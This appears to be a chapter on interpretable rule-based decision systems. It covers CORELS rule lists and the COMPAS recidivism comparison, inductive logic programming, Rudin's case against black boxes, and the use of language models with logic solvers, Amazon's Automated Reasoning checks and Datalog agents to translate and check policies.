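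For some tasks, nobody has managed to write adequate rules. A program meant to recognise huskies in photographs, for example, receives only the colour of each pixel. A rule about particular pixels fails when the dog moves, and a rule about pointed ears needs another rule to find the ears, which has the same problem. Language is similar, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it in more ways than anyone has listed. Training a model on many examples avoids the need to write such rules.

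Early successes of this kind came in tasks where mistakes do little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) lists handwriting recognition, image classification and online advertising as the tasks for which the field mainly developed. It criticizes people for now using the same sort of model for high-stakes decisions, mostly without trying to build one that a person can understand.

### How CORELS learns a rule list

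A computer can also learn rules from data. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produces a rule list, an ordered series of if-then-else rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) applied it to data on 6,907 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years.

CORELS starts from a set of candidate conditions. The researchers described each person by 13 yes-or-no features, such as being 18 to 20 years old or having more than three prior offences. As conditions, they kept the features and pairs of features that applied to enough people, about 122 in all. A rule list puts some of these conditions in order, and the first one that a person meets determines the prediction. Each rule predicts the most common outcome among the people whose prediction it determines.

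CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score on this objective:

score = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. With λ = 0.01, a three-rule list that gets 34% of cases wrong scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule adds another 0.01, so it has to correct the predictions for at least 1% of all cases to be worth adding. In the Florida experiment, with 6,217 people in each training set, that is about 62 people. The penalty keeps the list short and makes it harder for a coincidence among a few people to become a rule. The researchers have to choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

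Trying every list would take far too long, since 122 conditions can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three and 25 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS therefore uses branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a beginning once it cannot lead to a better list. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.37, and two rules at the start of another list already get 36% of all cases wrong. Later rules apply only to people not covered by the first two, so they can't correct those errors. Every list with this beginning scores at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so CORELS can discard them all without examining them.

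Other shortcuts work in a similar way. If two lists begin with the same conditions in a different order, those beginnings catch the same people, so CORELS keeps only the better one. Another shortcut uses the fact that when people have identical features but different outcomes, any list must get some of them wrong. That shortcut mattered most on the Florida data. Without it, the researchers had to stop the program before it finished.

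Once CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every possible list, it can certify that no list has a lower score. Proving that a list is the best usually takes much longer than finding it. On data about New York police searches, with a penalty of 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds on average but needed 70 seconds to finish the proof. With a penalty of 0.0025, which allows longer lists, these times rose to 56 seconds and about 27 minutes.

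The certificate covers only the chosen conditions, the chosen penalty and the training data, so it does not guarantee that the list will work well on new people. Older methods that pick rules one by one may produce a poor list because no short list is good or because they missed a better one, but CORELS rules out the second explanation.

### Three rules against COMPAS

With a penalty of 0.01, CORELS can produce this list for the Florida data:

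```
if       age is 18-20 and sex is male             predict yes
else if  age is 21-23 and prior offences are 2-3  predict yes
else if  prior offences are more than 3           predict yes
else                                              predict no
```

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets the second condition, so the model predicts a new charge. A 30-year-old with the same record meets none of the conditions, so the model predicts no new charge.

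The list became well known because of a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to give each person a risk score from 1 to 10, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica collected the Florida data and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Angelino and colleagues counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge and tested both methods on people whose records CORELS was not trained on. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The lists in this test used a penalty of 0.005 and had slightly different age bands from the well-known list.

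Rudin, a co-creator of CORELS, points out that experts designed COMPAS and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison therefore suggests that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it is weak evidence about the effect of complexity. The same experiment provides better evidence on complexity, because random forests, which combine many decision trees, and several other learned models did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy.

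However, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, except those who had reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the file and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the measured accuracy of COMPAS, but it makes that accuracy look more impressive than it is. A program that predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 55% of the time in the original file and 64% of the time in the corrected file, close to the 66% for COMPAS. The correction could also change the rule list, because each rule predicts the majority outcome.

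A more basic problem is that the file records criminal charges rather than crimes. Someone who reoffends but is never caught is counted as not reoffending, and heavier policing of a neighbourhood gives its residents longer records. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) uses the data for a technical comparison but accepts earlier criticism that the data contain no reliable measure of reoffending and that other recorded characteristics carry racial bias. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) repeats advice to stop demonstrating new fairness methods on this file, because results without context can mislead the debate on criminal justice. The comparison between CORELS and COMPAS is now mainly of historical interest. It made many people doubt that courts needed a secret formula, but it is weak evidence about how well any model predicts crime.

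### Learning rules about relationships

CORELS works on a table with one row per person, so it can use a relationship between two people only if someone has added a column for it. Inductive logic programming (ILP) can learn rules with variables for several people, such as the SWRL rule about uncles. An ILP program starts with background facts B, positive examples and negative examples. It looks for a set of rules H such that B and H together imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

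Suppose the benefits office has been paying a supplement for years but has lost the policy behind it. The files contain these facts and decisions:

```
lives_with(ana, ben)      disabled(ben)
lives_with(carl, dora)    disabled(dora)
lives_with(eve, finn)     disabled(gus)

positive examples:  supplement(ana), supplement(carl)
negative examples:  supplement(eve), supplement(gus)
```

Many ILP programs start with a rule that is too general and add conditions. A rule that gives everyone the supplement wrongly includes Eve and Gus. If the program adds the condition that the applicant is disabled, the rule covers only Gus, who did not get the supplement, so this is a dead end. The condition that the applicant lives with someone removes Gus but leaves Eve. A further condition, that the other person is disabled, removes Eve as well:

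```
supplement(X)  if  lives_with(X, Y) and disabled(Y)
```

This looks like a sensible policy for carers, and a caseworker could check it against what older colleagues remember. But many rules can fit four examples. If Ana and Carl applied in March and the other two did not, "applied in March" would fit just as well. That rule is also shorter, and ILP programs often prefer shorter rules. More examples would reduce the risk of choosing a rule that fits by coincidence, but they also make it more likely that the files contain a wrong decision, which the program must tolerate. The search also becomes much harder as the number of relations and variables grows.

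### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her definition of "interpretable" depends on the domain. Besides rules, it covers short scoring systems and other models whose form lets a person follow what they compute.

Rudin's most important claim is that accuracy and interpretability do not generally conflict when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age, debt and number of prior offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had collected it. Correcting these led to larger improvements.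 In 2018, a credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted just as well, and that one of them won a prize.

She also suggests why this might happen often. When data is limited, there are usually many models that predict about equally well, a collection she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory to explain her experience, and the set may not always contain a simple model. For rule lists, researchers can examine the set directly, because *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the near-optimal lists instead of one.

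A large Rashomon set has a drawback for the people affected, because their predictions can depend on which records were used for training. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times on the Florida data, leaving out a different tenth each time. Most runs produced a list of three rules, but some added a fourth that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get different predictions from the two lists. Both lists are easy to read and optimal for their training data, so he could fairly ask why a court used one and not the other.

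Some of Rudin's arguments concern how people use a model. If a clerk gets 1% of answers wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers contain at least one mistake. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out. Anyone who reads the three-rule list can see that it does not include the seriousness of the crime either.

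She suggests that governments could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least force the organisation to try them.

Interpretable models take more time and expertise to build, as Rudin acknowledges, and a small agency may have nobody who can do it. Rudin thinks the extra work is small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's freedom. Publishing a model may also help people game it. She replies that a model that can be gamed usually measures the wrong things, since people who improve a well-designed credit score also become better borrowers. Her reply is less convincing for fraud detection, because a careful fraudster who knew that the benefits office checks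 everyone with more than three changes of address would stop at three.

Others argue that a black box is acceptable if each person learns what would have changed the decision, for example that $1,000 less debt would have secured a loan. Rudin answers that such an explanation doesn't help anyone combine the model's result with information the model lacks. A judge who knows only that one fewer prior offence would have lowered a risk score cannot tell how much weight to give an unusually serious crime.

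The argument is weakest for images and text. A rule list over pixels would be useless, so Rudin turns to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as one sparrow's head with another's. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The user can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of similarity is learned, and it may be unclear why two heads count as alike. For general reading and writing, no interpretable model performs nearly as well as current language models.

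Even for tables of data, the proposed ban would apply only where the interpretable model performs equally well. A difference of only one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong predictions among 100,000 patients. Recent medical data can help to establish how often such differences occur.

### What readable models cost on medical data

Xu and colleagues compared ten established methods with rules drafted by a language model. Unlike a system that formalises a statute, the language model had no text to follow. It received statistical summaries of the training data and used its general medical knowledge to suggest thresholds. It then wrote a set of rules as Python code and made small changes based on their errors. The program kept every valid version and selected one using separate validation data. The final rules run without the language model.

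In one run on critical care data, the first draft identified about 95% of the positive cases but correctly ruled out only about 15% of the negative ones. The program selected the ninth revision, in which these two rates were much better balanced. An auditor can read each version and the reasons the language model generated for the changes, though those reasons may not describe how the model arrived at the changes.

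The researchers tested the methods on predicting depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on a private critical care dataset. Each test set had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for five methods, averaged over three runs, with the number of training cases at the top of each column:

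| Method | Depression, 1,000 | Depression, 3,000 | Critical care, 1,000 | Critical care, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 63.3% | 67.1% | 76.9% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 63.4% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 74.9% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 63.0% | 65.2% | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| CORELS | 60.2% | 59.8% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| Language model's rules | 58.3% | 56.1% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

XGBoost and LightGBM produce boosted trees, which are large collections of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The Explainable Boosting Machine adds up a separate curve for each measurement and sometimes a few combined effects. A person can inspect the curves one at a time, like the four numbers in the benefits office's learned score.

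With 1,000 training cases, the Explainable Boosting Machine was within half a percentage point of the best boosted trees on both tasks, a difference too small to mean much. With 3,000 cases, it was 3.6 points behind on depression and 1.3 points behind on critical care. CORELS was between 3 and 9 points behind, probably because it needs yes-or-no conditions, so it loses information when it cuts a blood measurement at a threshold, and because a short list of rules cannot combine many small effects. CORELS lost no accuracy on the recidivism data, perhaps because that data had few features and most were simple categories.

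The language model's rules were 5 to 13 points less accurate than the better boosted-tree method and slightly less accurate than CORELS, so the table does not support Xu and colleagues' description of them as comparable to state-of-the-art methods. The comparison also left out tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many tables and work on a new one with little or no further fitting, so the gap to the best current methods may be larger.

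The claim depends largely on the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a method finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On these test sets, a program that labels everyone as depressed has an F1 of 0.667. The language model's rules never exceeded 0.623 on depression, whatever the size of the training set. With ten training cases, they had the highest F1 of any method that didn't label everyone as depressed, but they classified only 53.3% of cases correctly.

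The critical care results with ten training cases are more encouraging. The language model's rules reached 64.1%, while none of the established methods in the comparison exceeded 60%. Medical knowledge evidently helps when there is almost no data. With 50 cases the advantage was gone, as the Explainable Boosting Machine reached 70.3% and the language model's rules 68.0%.

The rules also performed better than the other methods on critical care data when one outcome was 50 times as common as the other in training. But the researchers did not correct the other methods for this imbalance and left their cut-off at the usual 0.5. An analyst would normally do the correction and adjust the cut-off, so the test probably exaggerates the rules' advantage.

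Xu and colleagues also tested whether rules are easier to maintain, by simulating the change from SIRS to SOFA with only 40 new patients. Revised versions of the old rules were right 58.9% of the time, no better than the 59.1% for rules written from scratch for the same patients, but revising the old rules let a reviewer see which lines had changed.

### Rules as explanations of an opaque model

An agency that keeps its black box can still use rules to describe what the model does. A program examines many of the model's decisions and looks for patterns such as "if the applicant has a fraud penalty, the model rejects the application". Researchers usually rate such a rule by its confidence and support, as with the learned rules about films, but here support counts only the cases where both the rule's condition and its outcome occur.

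Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have a fraud penalty and a model refuses 190 of them. The rule "if an applicant has a fraud penalty, the application is refused" then has a support of 190/1,000 = 19% and a confidence of 190/200 = 95%. The other ten got the payment, so the rule is wrong about them. Rudin objects that a person who receives such an explanation can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) avoids exceptions by accepting only rules with 100% confidence. The paper studies systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. In its example, a user asks for an effective treatment for long COVID, and the system retrieves three documents and recommends calcium supplements, which do not work. The user wants to know which documents lead to bad advice.

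The user defines a test for the output, here whether the recommended treatment is missing from a list of effective ones. The method then runs the language model with different combinations of the three documents. It finds the rule that whenever the second document is present, the model recommends an ineffective treatment. This rule is valid only if the model does so in all four combinations that include the second document: alone, with the first, with the third, and with both. The method can also find rules for when a document is absent.

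Three documents give eight combinations, but ten give 1,024, and each may require a run of the language model. The method can skip many of them. For instance, if the model gives good advice with documents 1 and 2, then neither document guarantees bad advice on its own, and nor do the two together. The researchers don't use support, because they consider all possible combinations instead of a sample of past cases.

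These rules are useful to whoever manages the documents, who can check the second document and remove it. Because the method adds and removes documents itself, it gives better evidence of their influence than a pattern in old records would. But the guarantee covers only one question and one set of documents, and Rorseth and colleagues warn that a language model used to judge the answers may be inconsistent. The rule also doesn't show whether, for example, the answering model repeated the document's advice or misread a warning in it.

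A rule can match every output of a model and still be unfaithful to how the model computes them, because features often occur together. Rudin gives the example of a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. If race is correlated with both in the data, a post-hoc rule that attributes predicted arrests to the person being black could agree with most of the model's predictions. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The criticism does not affect ProPublica's finding that black people who did not reoffend were more likely to have received a high score, since that comes from counting errors.

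### A readable rule still needs a reason

A rule list has no such faithfulness problem, because the rule that applies to a person is the one that produced the prediction. But the rule may reflect a bias in the data. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020) describes a program that learned logical rules from the Florida data. When trained only for accuracy, it combined prior felonies with being African American to predict reoffending, in rules that anyone could read and object to.

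Bias is harder to see when a rule does not mention race. Angelino and colleagues included race as a feature for CORELS in one experiment, and none of the best lists used it. But the lists still wrongly predicted a new charge for black people much more often than for white people, as COMPAS did. Black people in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded offences, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. A reader cannot tell from the rule about more than three prior offences how much of that difference comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

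Some correlations may just reflect how people collected the data. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict whether the New York police would find a weapon on someone they searched. One of the lists predicts a weapon for anyone searched on transit authority property. People there might carry weapons more often, or officers there might search only when they have strong grounds for suspicion. In the second case, the rule would stop working if officers followed it and searched more people in stations, even though it is just as easy to read as in the first.

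Suppose a 19-year-old man with no prior offences asks why the list predicts that he will be charged again. The faithful answer is that he is male and aged 18 to 20, and that most such men who reached this rule in the training data faced a new charge. When Nora asks about the income limit, the benefits office can point to a section of the statute. The certificate of optimality shows only that no other list scored better on the Florida data, so it can't justify a rule as the statute does. Angelino and colleagues say that their models are unsuitable for making policy because the models are not causal and don't account for how serious different errors are. A court that wanted to detain the man would have to explain why his age and sex should count against him, and the rule list does not contain that explanation.

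## Can language models write the rules, and can rules check language models?

A rule taken from a statute has a justification that a rule learned from data lacks, but somebody first has to translate the statute into logic. Fariba Sadri took two months to translate about 50 pages of the British Nationality Act. A language model can draft such rules in minutes and can turn an applicant's letter into facts. In all the systems in this section, a language model translates text into rules or facts, and a rule engine or another logical solver derives the answer.

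In some systems built on this design, the solver's answer is the decision. In others, a language model answers the user directly and the solver only checks whether that answer agrees with the policy. In both cases, the solver works from the translation it receives.

### A refund policy with "unless"

Suppose a shop has this policy:

> Customers can return an item within 30 days for a refund. They need a receipt, unless the item is faulty.

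A correct translation needs two rules, because there are two ways to qualify:

```
refund(X)  if  days_since_purchase(X, D) and D <= 30 and receipt(X)
refund(X)  if  days_since_purchase(X, D) and D <= 30 and faulty(X)
```

Nora writes to the shop that she bought a kettle ten days ago, that it leaks, and that she has the receipt. The language model turns her message into facts:

```
days_since_purchase(kettle, 10)    receipt(kettle)    faulty(kettle)
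```

Either rule now gives her the refund. But "unless" often introduces a group that does not qualify, as in the benefits office's policy of paying residents with low incomes unless they are excluded. A language model that followed this pattern would write one rule:

```
refund(X)  if  days_since_purchase(X, D) and D <= 30
               and receipt(X) and not faulty(X)
```

The engine now refuses the refund, and it can justify the refusal in the style of s(CASP):

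```
not refund(kettle)  because
    days_since_purchase(kettle, 10)
    10 <= 30
    receipt(kettle)
    faulty(kettle)
```

All the facts are true and the conclusion follows from the rule, so a proof checker would accept the proof. Nora has lost her refund because the kettle is broken, and she would get her money back if it worked.

For items that come back within 30 days, the two translations compare like this:

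| Item | Correct rules | Mistranslated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt, not faulty | Refund | Refund |
| Receipt, faulty | Refund | No refund |
| No receipt, faulty | Refund | No refund |
| No receipt, not faulty | No refund | No refund |

A shop that tried the program only on working items would not notice the mistake.

*interwhen* (2026), which has language models turn policies into checking code, requires the translation to be sound and complete. A translation is sound if the code gives the same result as the written rule on every input, and complete if the code covers every rule in the policy. The mistranslated refund rule is unsound, while a program that omitted the sentence about receipts would be incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, a retail policy allows the credit for a cancelled order to go only to the original payment source. That rule is easy to encode, but an instruction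 such as "respond as soon as possible" is not, because it has no definite condition to test.

### Language models as ASP programmers

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) tests how well language models write answer set programs. The model receives a problem in English, general instructions and a short guide to ASP, but no worked examples of the task. It writes a program, which the solver clingo runs. The model is then given the output and can revise the program repeatedly until it accepts the result or reaches a limit.

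The six benchmarks include logic grid puzzles, unusual kinds of Sudoku, planning problems, and questions about rules with exceptions. The table gives the average accuracy of five models:

| Model | Answering alone | First ASP program | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3% | 65.1% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.4% | 36.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.3% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
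| DeepSeek V3 | 34.3% | 31.5% | 45.0% |
| Average | 51.3% | 54.6% | 78.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the revisions. The first programs o4-mini wrote were much less accurate than its direct answers, but after an average of two revisions it did far better with ASP than without.

The solver helped most with problems that need a long search. On the largest grid puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none alone and all of them with ASP, while generating a similar amount of text. The solver helped least on BoardgameQA, where the text contains conflicting rules and states which takes priority. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4% with ASP, although it rose from 88.0% to 92.0% for the four stronger models. Of the six benchmarks, BoardgameQA is probably the closest to applying a statute with exceptions, so the large average gain may not carry over to legal work.

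Ishay and Lee also classified the faults in the final programs on three sets of puzzles, leaving out DeepSeek V3:

| Fault | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs too long | 17 | 9 |
| Finds no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Finds a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed nearly all the faults that clingo reports as errors. It did not reduce the number of programs that ran but gave a wrong solution. Ishay and Lee suggest that fixing the syntax may have uncovered other mistakes in the same programs. Wrong solutions made up 19% of the faults before revision and 49% after.

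Revision stops when the model accepts a result, and sometimes that result is wrong. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong (50 of 989), compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3 (249 of 667). Stronger models released since then probably accept fewer wrong results. But the researchers could count the mistakes only because each puzzle has a known answer.

None of the six benchmarks contains a statute, a benefits policy or a tax code. A tax program can compile, finish quickly and produce a figure for every taxpayer while relying on a reading of the law that no court would accept. The solver's feedback cannot reveal this error because the solver has no access to the law. Even legally trained people disagreed when they encoded the same provisions, partly because the text was ambiguous, so there may be no agreed answer to score a model against. To check whether the code is legally correct,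 a lawyer has to compare it with the text, which Catala's layout makes possible, and test it on cases that courts have already decided.

### Adding rules to an existing program

An agency with a working rule base may only need a model to add to it when the policy changes. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, studied a task of this kind with questions about pictures, such as "Is there a small green cube in the scene?" In the systems they started from, neural networks turn the picture into facts about its objects and the question into a series of steps. An ASP program of between 56 and 72 rules, depending on the dataset, then carries out the steps. A rule for the step that keeps only green objects looks roughly like this:

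```
candidate(X, T+1)  if  keep_green(T) and candidate(X, T)
                       and colour(X, green)
```

If the question calls for this step at time T, any green object still under consideration remains a candidate at the next step.

Eiter and colleagues deleted rules from complete programs to imitate a new kind of question, and asked language models to write the missing rules. Their method gives the model example questions, sends back errors from the solver, and repeats earlier examples to check that the new rules haven't broken anything. They found that a few examples were enough to get correct rules. The extra prompting steps helped stronger models but sometimes hindered smaller ones.

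An inductive logic programming system would have to search for such a rule among the combinations of conditions its developer had allowed. A language model can guess most of it from the name of the step. This helps with colours, but less with a benefits statute, where "household" or "income" may have a legal definition that differs from the ordinary meaning. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning could then write a plausible rule for the wrong concept. The examples would reveal the error only if they included a case where the two meanings give different results. Similarly, a rule that ignored colour would pass if every cube in the example pictures was green.

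### Why derive the answer outside the model?

A language model can also answer a question directly and write out its reasoning, which is simpler than connecting it to a solver. But the written reasoning may not be the process that produced the answer, as the earlier experiment with moral dilemmas showed. Other work from 2026 raises the related problem that the reasoning may be invalid even when the answer is right. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by translating each written step into logic and checking it. When an external engine is used, the derivation is by design a faithful record of how the answer was reached, at least for the part of the work that the engine does.

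Models that write formal proofs themselves can also lose accuracy when the input is cluttered or incomplete. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) tested eight models on conclusions from three large ontologies. For each conclusion, the models had to select the statements it depends on, simplify them and write out a proof. Some did well overall, but performance fell by up to 47% when the input contained much irrelevant information and by up to 38% when premises were missing. Most of the eight were small open models, so the best current ones may lose less. But real case files usually have both problems, and irrelevant facts do not change what a rule engine derives.

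At a 2026 logic programming conference, Chitta Baral argued that logic programs could serve as an outside check on AI agents, which are language models that act by using tools. According to LPNMR's *Program* (2026), he proposed checking an agent's plans, tool calls and policy decisions before they reach a user or the next stage of the work.

### How Amazon's checks work

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run language models on its cloud. A company uploads a document such as a returns policy or a staff handbook, and the service turns it into a list of variables and a set of rules. For the shop, the rules could look like this, with `=>` meaning "if the first part is true, so is the second":

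```
(=> (and (<= days 30) hasReceipt)          refundDue)
(=> (and (<= days 30) isFaulty)            refundDue)
(=> (> days 30)                            (not refundDue))
(=> (and (not hasReceipt) (not isFaulty))  (not refundDue))
```

Each variable has a plain-language description. The description of `days` might say that it counts full days since the purchase and that two weeks means 14. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translating text accurately.

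When a customer asks the shop's chatbot a question, the check has two stages. First, several language models each translate the question and the chatbot's answer into logic. Circumstances such as "I bought it ten days ago" become premises, and the answer becomes a claim. Then an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, compares the claim with the rules. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors, and describes the second stage as mathematically sound if the translation is correct.

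Suppose the chatbot always answers that a refund is due. With the four rules above, the main verdicts would be:

| What the customer says | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bought ten days ago, has the receipt | VALID | The rules prove the answer |
| Bought 40 days ago, has the receipt | INVALID | The rules contradict the answer |
| Bought ten days ago | SATISFIABLE | The answer may be true or false, depending on what is missing |
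| Has the receipt and does not have it | IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules |
| Bought about a month ago | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagree about what the text means |

The last verdict depends on the models, since some might translate "about a month" as 30 days and others as 31. The service can also report that the input is too complex, or that it could not translate some or all of the text. If a text contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of their verdicts.

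A VALID verdict comes with the rules that prove the claim, which the company can keep for an audit. An INVALID verdict comes with the rules that the answer contradicts, which the company can pass back to the chatbot for another attempt. A SATISFIABLE verdict comes with two scenarios, one in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. For the customer who mentions neither a receipt nor a fault, these scenarios would show the chatbot what to ask about.

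Under negation as failure, by contrast, an engine with no record of a receipt or a fault would refuse the refund. Amazon's checks leave the missing facts open, as in the railway crossing example, where the bus waits for evidence that the track is clear. The drawback is that the rules must define who does not qualify as well as who does. Without the third rule, the answer to the customer who waited 40 days would be SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID, because the first two rules define when a refund is due but do not exclude refunds in other cases.

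Exceptions are harder to express in this kind of logic, because the rule writer cannot say that a general rule holds until there is evidence otherwise. When Ishay and Lee replaced ASP with SMT in their experiment, without a guide to either language, accuracy on one set of questions about defaults and exceptions fell from 92.9% to 35.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The SMT version answered "unknown" to 94.5% of these questions. A chatbot can use an "unknown" as a cue to ask the customer for more information, but the result suggests that a statute built on exceptions would need a lot of careful rewriting for Amazon's checks.

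### What does "99% accuracy" measure?

AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from language models in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

The wording is ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. If the figure means that the check recognises 99% of correct answers, it accepts 891 of the 900, but we don't know how many of the 100 wrong answers it also accepts. If it means that 99% of accepted answers are correct, then about one in every 100 accepted answers is wrong. The shop would care more about the second meaning, because accepted wrong answers reach customers. "Up to" also suggests that the figure is the best result rather than what a typical company can expect.

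Either way, the shop could not learn from the figure whether its own policy had been translated correctly. If the service made the mistake with "unless", it might produce the rule that a faulty item never qualifies for a refund. The chatbot could then correctly tell Nora that she is due a refund, and the check would mark that answer INVALID and advise against sending it. An accuracy test would count this verdict as a success if it compared it with the encoded rules, but not if it compared it with the policy as the shop meant it.

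There seems to be no independent test of the 99% figure. *VERAFI* (2025), which applies similar methods to finance, says that the service implements the approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by Amazon's own researchers. The announcement that gives the figure also promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees", but these can apply only to the solver's stage.

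### An investigation that anyone can rerun

Researchers at the Bank of Italy and two universities have used Vadalog, the Bank's rule engine, to record an investigation longer than a single chatbot exchange, with a language model planning the work. In the main example of *VADAOrchestra*, an analyst asks whether the largest exposures of a bank called Gamma pose a concentration risk. An exposure is the total that a bank has lent or committed to one borrower, and the limit in this example is 25% of the bank's capital.

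The model chooses from a set of tools, most of which are Vadalog programs that people wrote in advance. The system knows which tools depend on others. If the model asks for exposures, the system first runs the tools for loans and credit lines, so the model can't leave them out. The results show two large borrowers, both below the limit:

| Borrower | Exposure | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralLinker | 11.5 million | 14.375% |
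| DeepLogic | 13.1 million | 16.375% |

The model detects that the two companies have similar profiles and looks up their owners. Both belong to the same fund. The model then writes new rules that add up exposures by ultimate owner, and Vadalog calculates that the bank has 24.6 million, or 30.75% of its capital, at risk with one group, which exceeds the limit.

The system records every tool call and new rule as one Vadalog program. An auditor with the same data can rerun this program and get the same results without the language model. The program is much stronger evidence than a written explanation because it records what the system did.

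But the record contains only the steps that the model selected. If it had not detected the similarity between the two companies, it might have stopped after the first check, and the auditor could still have reproduced the finding that no borrower exceeds the limit. A fixed requirement to look up the owner of every large borrower would be safer here than relying on the model to flag suspicious cases.

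The rules that the model writes along the way also need review, because the system checks only their syntax before running them. In the printed example, the rule that prepares the final sum appears to keep the owner and the amount but drop the borrower's name. Datalog relations are sets, so identical entries count only once. If both companies had owed 12 million, the sum could have come to 12 million instead of 24 million, making the bank appear to be within the limit. The example gives the right answer because the actual amounts differ.

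The researchers tested VADAOrchestra on 278 questions about anonymised data from a European central bank, and compared it with an agent that had the same prewritten tools but could not write new rules. With GPT-4o, VADAOrchestra gave exactly the expected answer in 65% of cases and the simpler agent in 63%. With Llama 3.3, a smaller model, VADAOrchestra scored 50% and the simpler agent 58%, mainly because the model wrote rules that were syntactically correct but wrong. VADAOrchestra's advantage was clearer on questions that required combining many records, where the simpler agent had to do the counting and adding itself. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably write better rules.

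### Datalog as a language for agents

VADAOrchestra uses Vadalog within a planned investigation. Pinheiro (2026), in *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt*, goes further and proposes that agents act by writing Datalog instead of the usual Python or SQL. The agent works in a session that keeps its rules and all the conclusions that follow from them. If a user asks for a person's ancestors, the agent writes two rules that define the term. If the user then asks which of those ancestors are women, the agent needs only one more rule. When a rule or a fact changes, the engine updates the conclusions that depend on it and reports how many facts it added and removed.

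The purpose is to avoid repeated work, and agents reused an earlier definition in 179 of the 180 cases where it could help with a later question. On a database of 13 million facts, a series of seven questions took Claude Haiku 5.5 a median of 31 seconds with Datalog, 48 with SQL and 56 with Python. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 was as fast with SQL as with Datalog, because it stored intermediate results itself. Models have probably seen much less Datalog than SQL or Python. Even so, when the database already contained everything that followed from its standard rules, Haiku answered 66 of 69 separate questions correctly with Datalog and between 67 and 69 with the other languages, a difference that was not statistically significant.

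The system could help an auditor, although Pinheiro does not present it as a means of accountability. The agent's definitions are short rules that a person can read, and the reported changes show what each one did. An auditor would also need a permanent log, because the agent can withdraw a rule and the session then drops everything that depended on it. Reuse also has a drawback, since a mistake in a definition affects every later question that relies on it.

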